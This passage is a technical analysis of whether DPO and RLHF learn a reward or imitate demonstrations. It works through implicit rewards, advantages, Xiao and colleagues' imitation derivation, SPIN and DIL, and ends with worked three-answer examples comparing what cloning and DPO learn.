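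Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, added the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its pretrained original to the log-probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. The combination behaved roughly like a fine-tuned version of the large model. With GPT-4 as judge, it recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. One of the small models was Vicuna, which its developers had trained by behavior cloning, that is, supervised learning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Mitchell and colleagues still call Vicuna's log-ratio an implicit reward.

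Later work extends the idea to supervised fine-tuning. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) treats models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO as having implicitly learned the reward in their datasets. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extracts a reward for each token from a model trained only on demonstrations, by comparing that model with a reference such as an earlier version of itself. If a model trained only on demonstrations also has an implicit reward, having one does not distinguish DPO from imitation.

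The reply is that DPO fits the log-ratio to comparisons, whereas behavior cloning does not correct it when it disagrees with a judgment of quality. A clone's log-ratio measures how much more often the demonstrators give an answer than the reference policy does. Suppose the demonstrators answered the example prompt with A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. A perfect clone's implicit rewards would be 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69, in the opposite order to the labelers' rewards of 0, 1 and 2. They would match the labelers' rewards, up to a constant, only if the demonstrators happened to give each answer as often as the optimal policy does.

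This reply depends on the comparisons, not on the aim of fitting a reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) fits the same log-ratio as a reward, but to demonstrations. Each training step raises the implicit reward of a demonstrated answer and lowers that of an answer the model has just written. Because the model's probabilities always add up to one, the term for its own answers averages out to zero, and the expected step is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The method is therefore behavior cloning on average, even though its derivation includes a reward.

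The reply shows that DPO differs from behavior cloning, but it leaves open how well the fitted reward ranks answers outside the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left that question to future work. In their one test on unfamiliar inputs, they gave news articles to models trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than the human-written ones in 36% of cases, against 26% for the PPO model's. That is evidence about how well the policy writes. A policy can write well even if its log-ratios rank other models' answers poorly, so that ranking ability needs to be measured separately.

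The reply also depends on the assumption that the labels reflect judgments of quality. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the label records only whether the strong or the weak model wrote the answer. DPO still fits a reward to those pairs, but the reward may measure only how closely an answer resembles the strong model's, in which case learning a reward is hard to distinguish from imitation.

### Reward, Q-value or advantage

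The code that Rafailov and colleagues published for DPO returns the log-ratios in a variable called "rewards". They might be better described as Q-values or advantages, two other quantities from reinforcement learning. The distinction matters once an answer consists of several steps. A Q-value is the total reward to come if the learner takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. The value of a situation is the total reward to come if the learner acts optimally from there. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the situation, so it measures how much worse the action is than the best one available.

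Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, first picking a method and then stating a result. All the reward comes at the end. A correct result is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a flawed method leads at best to a partly correct result worth 4.

| Step | Reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the sound method | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pick the flawed method | 0 | 4 | −6 |
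| Sound method, then correct result | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sound method, then wrong result | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Flawed method, then partly correct result | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flawed method, then wrong result | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Picking the flawed method earns the same immediate reward as picking the sound one, but its advantage is −6 because it leads to 6 points less reward later.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read DPO token by token in these terms. The situation $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the steps. At every token, the best policy maximizes the average Q-value minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This is the original problem again, with a token in place of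 the answer and the Q-value in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution. Rearranged as before, with $s'$ for the situation after the token, the solution is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The log-ratio for a single token is therefore an advantage. (The value $V^*$ here is a smoothed version of the one in the table, because the KL penalty keeps the policy from always taking the best action.) A language model computes a raw score for each token before it outputs probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that these scores are the optimal Q-values for some reward, with the KL penalty counted in. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) proves much the same thing for models in supervised fine-tuning. Because Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' result holds for any language model, the triviality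 objection applies again at the level of tokens. The reply is again that DPO uses comparisons to select which reward the Q-values belong to.

Comparisons determine less about the reward of each token than about the reward of a whole answer. Potential-based shaping adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the situation and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the value, shaping turns the reward column of the table into the advantage column. For example, the reward for picking the flawed method changes from 0 to 0 + 4 − 10 = −6. Over a complete answer, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so every answer's total falls by the same 10 points.

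Lamparth and colleagues describe DPO's implicit reward at the token level as an advantage that is "fixed only up to potential-based shaping". For a whole answer, they add, this ambiguity reduces to the familiar constant for each prompt. A given model's log-ratio is a definite number, but which reward it represents remains open. A labeler who gives 10 points for a sound method and takes them all away for a wrong result would make the same choices as one who cares only about results. A low score on a token therefore means that the token made a good answer less likely, but doesn't show that labelers object to the token itself.

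Some evidence suggests that trained models' token scores behave this way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit reward changed at the tokens containing the errors and little elsewhere. But this was one of a few hand-picked examples, and the team called for larger studies.

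*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) gives a reason for caution about related models that judge reasoning step by step. Training fits a complete answer's log-ratio to a label for that answer, but people use the models to score unfinished answers. *Se-DPO* (2026), which still describes DPO as learning a reward for each token, tracked the token scores during training. The overall ranking of tokens by the size of their scores grew steadily closer to the final ranking, but the set of highest-ranked tokens overlapped only partly with the final set.

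*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument, about people rather than DPO. Researchers usually assume that people compare two stretches of behavior by adding up the reward in each. In one of the paper's examples, both stretches last two steps and each step loses a point, so the totals are equal. But one follows the best route, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than optimal behavior would have. Most people would prefer the first. Comparing advantages explains that preference, but comparing totals does not. If people judge this way, a network trained to predict their choices learns advantages, even if its developers call the output a reward.

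Mistaking an advantage function for a reward is often harmless. Knox and colleagues prove that an exact advantage function, used as a reward, has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Errors in a learned advantage function can do damage, because they may let an agent earn more reward by going around in circles forever or by stopping too soon. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, the team compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them a bias toward or against stopping correctly predicted which method did better.

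The two accounts of human judgment predict the same choices for the usual DPO data. Knox and colleagues show that this holds when both stretches start from the same situation, run to the end, and involve no chance in what follows each action. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions. In the two-step example, each of the four possible answers has a total advantage 10 below its total reward, so a labeler's choices between them can't show which quantity the labeler had in mind. It is therefore accurate to call the score of a complete answer to a single prompt a "reward", though a token's score is better called an "advantage".

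Whether the learned score is a reward or an advantage matters in conversations, where Knox and colleagues treat each full response as one action and the user's reply as what follows it. A clarifying question may have little value in itself but still be the best response, because it leads to a better answer two turns later. A labeler who prefers it has judged its advantage. Two-stage RLHF for chat models optimized each response as though the conversation ended there, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward but makes sense if the score already includes the value of later turns. The same is true of DPO on single turns from longer conversations. A score that includes later turns depends on how users tend to respond, so it might not carry over to users who behave differently, whereas a true reward would.

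## The argument that preference training is imitation, and its converse

Rafailov and colleagues start from a reward and derive a loss on pairs of answers. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, starts from imitation, arrives at the same loss, and concludes that RLHF "implicitly performs imitation learning on the preference data distribution". If that is right, RLHF and DPO both aim at the distribution of chosen answers, and the reward is only an intermediate step. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) had already described RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning applied to an imitation problem, but the later paper gives a derivation that we can check.

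### From chosen answers to the Bradley–Terry loss

The derivation begins by writing the policy as the reference policy tilted by a reward:

$$\pi_\phi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)}{Z_\phi(x)}, \qquad Z_\phi(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big).$$

This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with beta set to 1. Here it is only notation and does not restrict what the model can be, because every model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward.

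Xiao and colleagues then fit the tilted policy to the chosen answers as behavior cloning would, by minimizing the forward KL divergence from their distribution, $p_c$. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_c\sim p_c}\big[-r_\phi(x,y_c) + \log Z_\phi(x)\big].$$

So far the method is ordinary imitation. The loss reaches its minimum when the tilted policy equals $p_c$, and it does not involve the rejected answers.

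Since nobody can compute $Z_\phi(x)$, Xiao and colleagues replace the reference distribution inside its sum with an even mixture of the two answers in the pair, giving each a probability of one half. Writing $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-r_c + \log\!\big(\tfrac12 e^{r_c} + \tfrac12 e^{r_r}\big) = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) - \log 2.$$

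Since $\log 2$ is a constant, this is the loss for training an explicit reward model.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, an ordinary language model learns to match the tilted policy, with the reward divided by beta, by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. This is the same as maximizing the RLHF objective, as the derivation of DPO showed. Xiao and colleagues call this stage distillation, the usual name for training one model to reproduce another's behavior. They conclude that when beta is 1, the final model, the tilted policy and the distribution of chosen answers are identical at the optimum.

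If supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and RLHF have the same optimum, why does supervised fine-tuning usually do worse? They argue that real models never match the target exactly, so the direction of the KL divergence matters, and the reverse direction used in RLHF favors a model that concentrates on a few good answers.

### The replacement step

The conclusion depends on replacing the reference distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with a distribution over only the two answers in the pair, which changes from pair to pair. Everywhere else in the argument, including the distillation stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed distribution over all answers to a prompt. The claimed equality holds only if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same distribution throughout.

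The replacement can be read more charitably as an estimate of $Z_\phi(x)$. If both answers came from the reference policy, the average of $e^{r}$ over the two is an unbiased estimate, and it doesn't matter which answer won. But the loss contains the logarithm of this average, which on average underestimates $\log Z_\phi(x)$. The size of this error depends on the reward, so the replacement changes both the value of the loss and the location of its minimum.

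We can work out where the minimum goes when labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model with some reward $r^*$ and both answers come from the reference policy. The reward-model loss then recovers $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt. The distribution of chosen answers is

$$p_c(y\mid x) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\big].$$

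The expectation is the answer's chance of beating a random answer from the reference policy, so it cannot exceed 1. An answer can therefore be at most twice as common among the chosen answers as under the reference policy, however high its reward. The RLHF optimum has no such limit, because its weights grow exponentially with the reward. On standard preference data, the RLHF optimum thus differs from the distribution of chosen answers, even with beta at 1.

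Without the replacement, the proof correctly shows that fitting a tilted policy to the chosen answers and then distilling it with beta set to 1 reproduces the chosen answers. But this procedure is supervised fine-tuning in two stages. The argument uses the rejected answers only in the replacement.

Taken literally, the replacement turns the tilted policy into a choice between two answers, and training makes that choice match the labeler's. So the Bradley–Terry loss imitates the labeler's choices rather than the writing of whoever produced the chosen answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise treats DPO as a "preference-prediction problem".

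Swamy and colleagues describe two-stage RLHF with the same sequence of divergences, forward KL for the reward model and then reverse KL for the policy. They do not need the replacement, because their first stage fits the data on which answer won each comparison.

### When DPO copies an expert exactly

There is one kind of data for which the imitation reading is exactly right. Suppose each chosen answer comes from an expert with distribution $p_E$, and each rejected answer comes independently from the reference policy. Nobody judges quality, and the label records only who wrote which answer. Now take all the pairs that consist of the same two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The expert wrote $y_1$ with a frequency proportional to $p_E(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)$, and wrote $y_2$ with a frequency proportional to $p_E(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the share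 of these pairs in which $y_1$ is the chosen answer is

$$\frac{p_E(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{p_E(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)+p_E(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_E(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_E(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(p_E/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. A pairwise loss is lowest when the predicted shares are correct, so the optimal reward is this log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. In DPO the implicit reward takes its place, and solving for the policy gives

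$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When beta is 1, the reference probabilities cancel and DPO reproduces the expert exactly, provided the model can represent the expert and training reaches the optimum. This result requires no assumption about human judgment.

The model stops between the reference policy and the expert when beta is above 1, and overshoots the expert when beta is below 1. Xiao and colleagues tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. At 0.1, if the expert gives an answer twice as often as the reference policy does, that answer's weight is multiplied by about a thousand before rescaling. So even on purely imitative data, DPO with typical settings trains the model toward an exaggerated version of the expert.

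Xiao and colleagues argue on much the same grounds that DPO is a special case of imitation learning. They treat its loss as contrastive predictive coding, a technique that trains a scoring function to pick a real sample out of decoys. The best scoring function is again the log-ratio of the two distributions. Their substitution gives the DPO loss only when beta is 1, although they write the result for any beta.

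Ordinary preference data do not fit this case. When a labeler picks the better of two answers from the same model, the two are not independent samples from an expert and the reference policy, and the rejected answer tends to be worse than a typical one. The source of the answers can still affect what DPO learns. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, for a finite set of answers, the DPO loss has a unique optimum for each sampling distribution. At that optimum, every answer's predicted win rate against sampled opponents equals its actual win rate. The optimum can depend on the sampling distribution when people's choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but not when they follow it and the distribution covers every answer.

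Pairs from two different models are an intermediate case. If the rejected answers come independently from a distribution $p_r$, the optimal reward is $\log(p_c/p_r)$, and the target of DPO with beta at 1 is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p_c/p_r$, rescaled. The Olmo 3 pairs are of this kind, with chosen answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. The target for these pairs is the starting model shifted in the direction in which the strong model differs from the weak one, rather than a copy of the strong model. This may explain why DPO helped when imitating the same strong model did harm.

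### Direct imitation learning

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method, direct imitation learning (DIL), that pursues imitation openly. It sets out to minimize the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the distribution of chosen answers. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ turns this into the RLHF objective with $\log(p_c/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and beta at 1. At the optimum, the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals $p_c/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so DIL trains $\rho$ as an estimate of that density ratio. Its default loss comes from a least-squares method:

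$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DIL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\rho(x,y_c)+\tfrac12\,\rho(x,y_r)^2\big].$$

Each answer contributes separately, without a Bradley–Terry comparison, and the loss has no beta to tune.

In the derivation, the squared term averages over samples from the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected answers instead, since they also want to make those less likely. This changes the loss's target for $\rho$ to $p_c/p_r$, so in practice DIL learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, much as DPO does. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also depart from the theory by averaging each answer's log-probability over its tokens to avoid a bias toward certain lengths.

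The main experiments used two base models from 2023 and 2024, and six benchmarks that include GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and measure | Fine-tuned starting model | DPO | DIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average of six benchmarks | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, average of six benchmarks | 38.1 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 49.0 |

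DIL also beat six other preference methods on all six benchmarks with Llama-3-8B. With Mistral-7B, it beat them all on five benchmarks, but three of them did better on the sixth, GSM8K. About two thirds of DIL's average advantage over DPO comes from GSM8K, where DPO made both models worse. Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's advantage partly to a smaller fall in the probability of chosen answers.

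In another experiment, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DIL's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 60% of the time in summarization and 65% in dialogue, compared with 58% and 59% for DPO. A perfect copy of the chosen answers would win half the time, so by GPT-4's judgment the model did better than the answers it was supposed to imitate. This could be because training contrasts the chosen answers with rejected ones, or because minimizing the reverse KL divergence tends to concentrate the model on a few good answers. Either way, DIL's success does not show that RLHF is imitation.

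*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that comes closer to pure imitation. It proves that the method converges to the distribution of preferred answers as the amount of data grows, without assuming any model of how people choose. On several benchmarks, the method matched or beat KTO and BCO, two DPO-style methods that learn from single answers marked good or bad.

### Demonstrations preferred to the model's own answers

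Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, put the expert case into practice. Their method, SPIN, needs only demonstrations. A frozen copy of the model answers the same prompts, and training teaches the model to prefer the demonstrated answer to the copy's answer. The frozen copy is also the reference policy, and a copy of the newly trained model replaces it after each round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for training language models, describes SPIN's loss as identical to DPO's.

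Chen and colleagues prove the formula for $\pi^*$ given above for each round of SPIN, with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of beta. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training is perfect, one round is enough to reach the demonstrators' distribution. No function can then distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrators', so another round would change nothing and the implicit reward would be zero everywhere. The same happens in GAIL when the learner matches the expert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this target limits performance.

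The SPIN paper nevertheless calls SPIN and DPO fundamentally different, mainly because DPO needs preference labels and is not inherently iterative. These differences concern where the pairs come from. Given the same pairs and reference policy, the two methods make the same update when both use a logistic loss. Since SPIN is an imitation method and DPO on labelers' judgments is not, the loss alone doesn't determine whether a method imitates.

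The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and raised the average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over several rounds. Two further passes of supervised fine-tuning over the full dataset added less than one point. SPIN did about as well after one round as a version of the starting model trained with DPO on roughly 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, and it did better after two.

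SPIN improved the model when more fine-tuning did not, which is surprising because both train the model to match the demonstrators' distribution. It is more surprising given Swamy and colleagues' proof that a variant of SPIN has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning. In their variant, the loss is linear and the model writes new rejected answers at every step. The gradient term that pushes the model away from its own answers then averages to zero, leaving only the term that pushes it toward the demonstrations. The same happens with the similar method in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*.

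Unlike this variant, SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it uses a logistic loss and keeps the rejected answers fixed during each round. At the start of a round, when every pair has the same weight and the rejected answers are fresh samples, its expected gradient is still that of supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by $\lambda/2$. After that, the rejected answers go out of date, so the gradient term that lowers their probability no longer averages to zero. The logistic loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues avoided the linear loss because, on fixed answers, a model can lower it without limit by driving the probability of its old answers toward zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an advantage for SPIN, and it doesn't apply to pairs in which a labeler judged both answers.

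### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* argues the converse, that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward. It starts from a general imitation objective: minimizing an f-divergence between the learner's behavior and the expert's, plus beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The f-divergences include the KL divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. A standard duality turns this objective into a search for a reward that contains the RLHF problem as an inner problem. According to the paper, substituting the known solution of the RLHF problem and choosing total variation as the f-divergence gives the supervised fine-tuning loss.

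The choice of total variation does not work. The duality involves a function $f^*$, the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence, and the paper takes $f^*$ to be the identity. For total variation, this is true only between −½ and ½, but implicit rewards can take any value. In a related derivation in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) keep within this limit by first passing the implicit reward through a function that stays between 0 and ½. If we keep the limit in the imitation objective and set beta to 1, the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most about 2.7. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit. The original objective also penalizes departures from the reference policy, so its optimum is generally a compromise between that policy and the expert's distribution, which is the optimum of supervised fine-tuning.

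The derivation by Xiao and colleagues gives a corrected version of the claim if we stop before they replace the reference distribution. Their loss for the tilted policy, $-r_\phi+\log Z_\phi$ averaged over the data, is the supervised fine-tuning loss up to a constant, so searching for the best reward is the same problem as searching for the best policy. Xiao and colleagues call this imitation. We could equally call it inverse reinforcement learning, because the fitted reward is one that the demonstrators' behavior would maximize, with the KL penalty included. But as before, this reward measures quality only if the demonstrators give each answer as often as the optimal RLHF policy would, and we cannot test that from demonstrations alone.

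The practical advice in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* does not depend on the proof. The reference policy contributes only a constant to the fine-tuning loss, so nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. The paper recommends a smaller learning rate to compensate, and reports that this raised a win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5%. Smaller learning rates can help for many reasons, so the improvement is little evidence about whether fine-tuning learns a reward.

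*Beyond Imitation* has more relevant evidence. It derives supervised fine-tuning as a special case of inverse Q-learning, the approach behind IQ-Learn. It then recovers token rewards from a fine-tuned model and uses them for further reinforcement learning. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones on instruction-following benchmarks, which suggests the recovered rewards were good enough to improve the policy they came from.

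*GFT* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can be seen as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. The model receives a reward only when it reproduces the demonstrated answer, and the reward is divided by that answer's probability to correct for how rarely this happens. The expected gradient is then the same as in supervised fine-tuning. Training this way would be impractical for long answers, because the model would almost never reproduce one word for word.

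### Bayesian inference and divergence estimation

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers a third description, in which the optimal RLHF policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior. A posterior is a prior distribution multiplied by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescaled. Here the reference policy is the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood. Maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing the reverse KL divergence from this posterior, a standard technique called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the equivalence was already known in research that treats control as an inference problem.

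Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect, and earlier experiments had found a loss of fluency and diversity. Generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimizing a forward KL divergence, which is not a reinforcement learning objective. They infer that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes a reward.

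The first half of that argument looks weaker now, since the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 uses no KL penalty and still improves the model. Diversity may matter less on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that in translation people might care only about the best output. Training may also stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian result, notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

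The Bayesian view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both match a distribution, so on this view imitation and reward learning differ in whether developers specify the target with samples from it or with a prior and a score. When DPO's pairs set an expert's answers against the reference policy's, both descriptions apply, because the score is the log-ratio between the expert's and the reference policy's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given, so the Bayesian view leaves open whether a score fitted to comparisons is a good one.

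Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, deal with the fitting itself. They use the fact that an f-divergence between two distributions measures how well the best possible function can tell them apart:

$$D_f(p_c\,\|\,p_r) = \sup_T\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_c}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}[f^*(T(y))].$$

If $T$ is an increasing function of the implicit reward, training the policy to maximize the right-hand side yields an estimate of the divergence between chosen and rejected answers. In this sense, KTO estimates total variation, BCO estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the team's own method, KLDO, estimates the KL divergence. For DPO, the team's slides list only a "DPO-induced divergence", which is defined by the DPO loss, so the new label adds little here. The first version of the paper claimed that alignment methods "fundamentally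 function as divergence estimators", whereas the published version says only that they "can be understood as" such.

Behavior cloning minimizes the divergence between the model and the demonstrators, whereas the framework of Haldar, Wang and colleagues estimates the divergence between chosen and rejected answers. Those answers stay fixed, and the policy learns the function that best separates them. For KLDO, the general formula in *f-GRPO and Beyond* gives an optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_c/p_r)^{1/\beta}$. DPO has the same optimum when chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources. This optimum equals the chosen distribution if the rejected answers come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is 1.

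The framework also extends beyond preference data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) treats KTO, BCO and KLDO as special cases of one objective. Haldar, Mei and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning on math problems, using above-average answers as the chosen ones and below-average answers as the rejected ones. The framework can therefore describe both SPIN, which imitates, and reinforcement learning from checked answers, which does not. We have to know how developers sorted the answers into two groups to tell these methods apart.

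## A worked example: what each method would learn from the same comparisons

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and training can set their probabilities freely. We can then calculate what behavior cloning and DPO would learn from a given set of comparisons. Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum as DPO here, so it needs no separate calculation. In a real language model, making A more likely also changes the probabilities of answers that resemble A. This example ignores that effect, as do Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, to isolate how a training method combines people's judgments. Even here, DPO may copy the chosen answers, exaggerate them or favor a different answer, depending on where the pairs come from, beta and how often labelers disagree.

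### Answers ranked by labelers

Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, and let the reference policy give each answer a probability of one third. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. They judge these two pairs equally often and never compare A with C.

Cloning the chosen answers favors B. A wins 73% of its comparisons but appears in only half the pairs, so it supplies 37% of the chosen answers. B appears in every pair and wins 27% of the time against A and 73% against C, so it supplies half of the chosen answers.

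DPO matches the win rates instead. Its loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. With beta at 1, the optimal policy weights the three answers by $e^2$, $e$ and 1, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second row of the table. Halving beta squares the weights.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
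| Cloning the chosen answers | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| DPO, beta 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

With beta at 0.1, DPO would make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. A beta of 0.1 is still in use. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026), which proposes a more stable preference loss, uses it for the DPO models in its comparisons.

DPO also learns a preference between A and C, a pair that nobody judged. The two gaps add up to 2, so the implicit reward predicts that 88% of labelers would prefer A to C. The prediction is correct here because the labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which gaps add up. If the labelers actually preferred C to A, the data would not show it.

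Suppose labelers now compare A with C as often as the other two pairs. Cloning gives 54% to A, 33% to B and 13% to C, so the most likely answer changes from B to A even though the labelers' preferences have not changed. The DPO optimum stays the same. In this example DPO behaves like a method that learns a reward, because it recovers the labelers' rewards regardless of how often each answer appears in a pair.

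The calculation requires some disagreement among labelers. Holliday and colleagues use a 1957 theorem that guarantees a single finite optimum if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. For example, A must have beaten B and B must have beaten A, either directly or through other answers. Labelers who pick the better answer 73% of the time soon produce such chains.

### An expert's answers against the model's own

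Now suppose that, as in the first round of SPIN, an expert writes every chosen answer, the reference policy independently writes every rejected one, and nobody judges which is better.

| Source or method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reference policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cloning the chosen answers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| DPO, beta 2 | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| DPO, beta 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
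| DPO, beta 0.5 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

In 18% of all pairs, the expert wrote A and the reference policy wrote B. In 6%, the reverse happened. A therefore beats B three times out of four, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 3. The gap between the two answers' log density ratios is also log 3, because the expert gives A three times as often as the reference policy does and B just as often.

The formula derived earlier multiplies each reference probability by the density ratio raised to the power 1/beta. When beta is 1, the result is the expert's distribution. Setting beta to 0.5 squares the ratios, which gives weights of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 for C. Dividing these weights by their total of 2.12 gives the last row.

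Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* for any two independent sources of chosen and rejected answers, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become, and that expecting much better answers would be unreasonable. With beta at 1 and rejected answers from the reference policy, the model does exactly as well as the expert, but with a smaller beta it can do better. If the answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 as before, the expert's answers average 1.5 and those of the DPO model with beta at 0.5 average 1.84. This improvement depends on the expert's favorite also being the best answer. If B were the best, DPO would still have cut its probability from 30% to 14%, because the labels show only which source each answer came from.

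The formula does not apply to pairs that a labeler has ranked, because the winner and the loser of a comparison are not independent. When beta is 1 and all three pairs in the ranked example are judged equally often, the formula would give A 77%, but the optimum is 67%.

Even with independent sources, DPO can move the model away from the distribution of chosen answers. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the reverse arrangement, in which the chosen answers come from the reference policy, and derives which rejected answers would lead DPO to a given target. For DPO to reach the expert's distribution with beta at 1, the rejected answers would have to be A 2% of the time, B 10% and C 87%. Cloning the chosen answers, half of which are C, would leave the model where it started. DPO would cut C from 50% to 10%, because C is even more common among the rejected answers.

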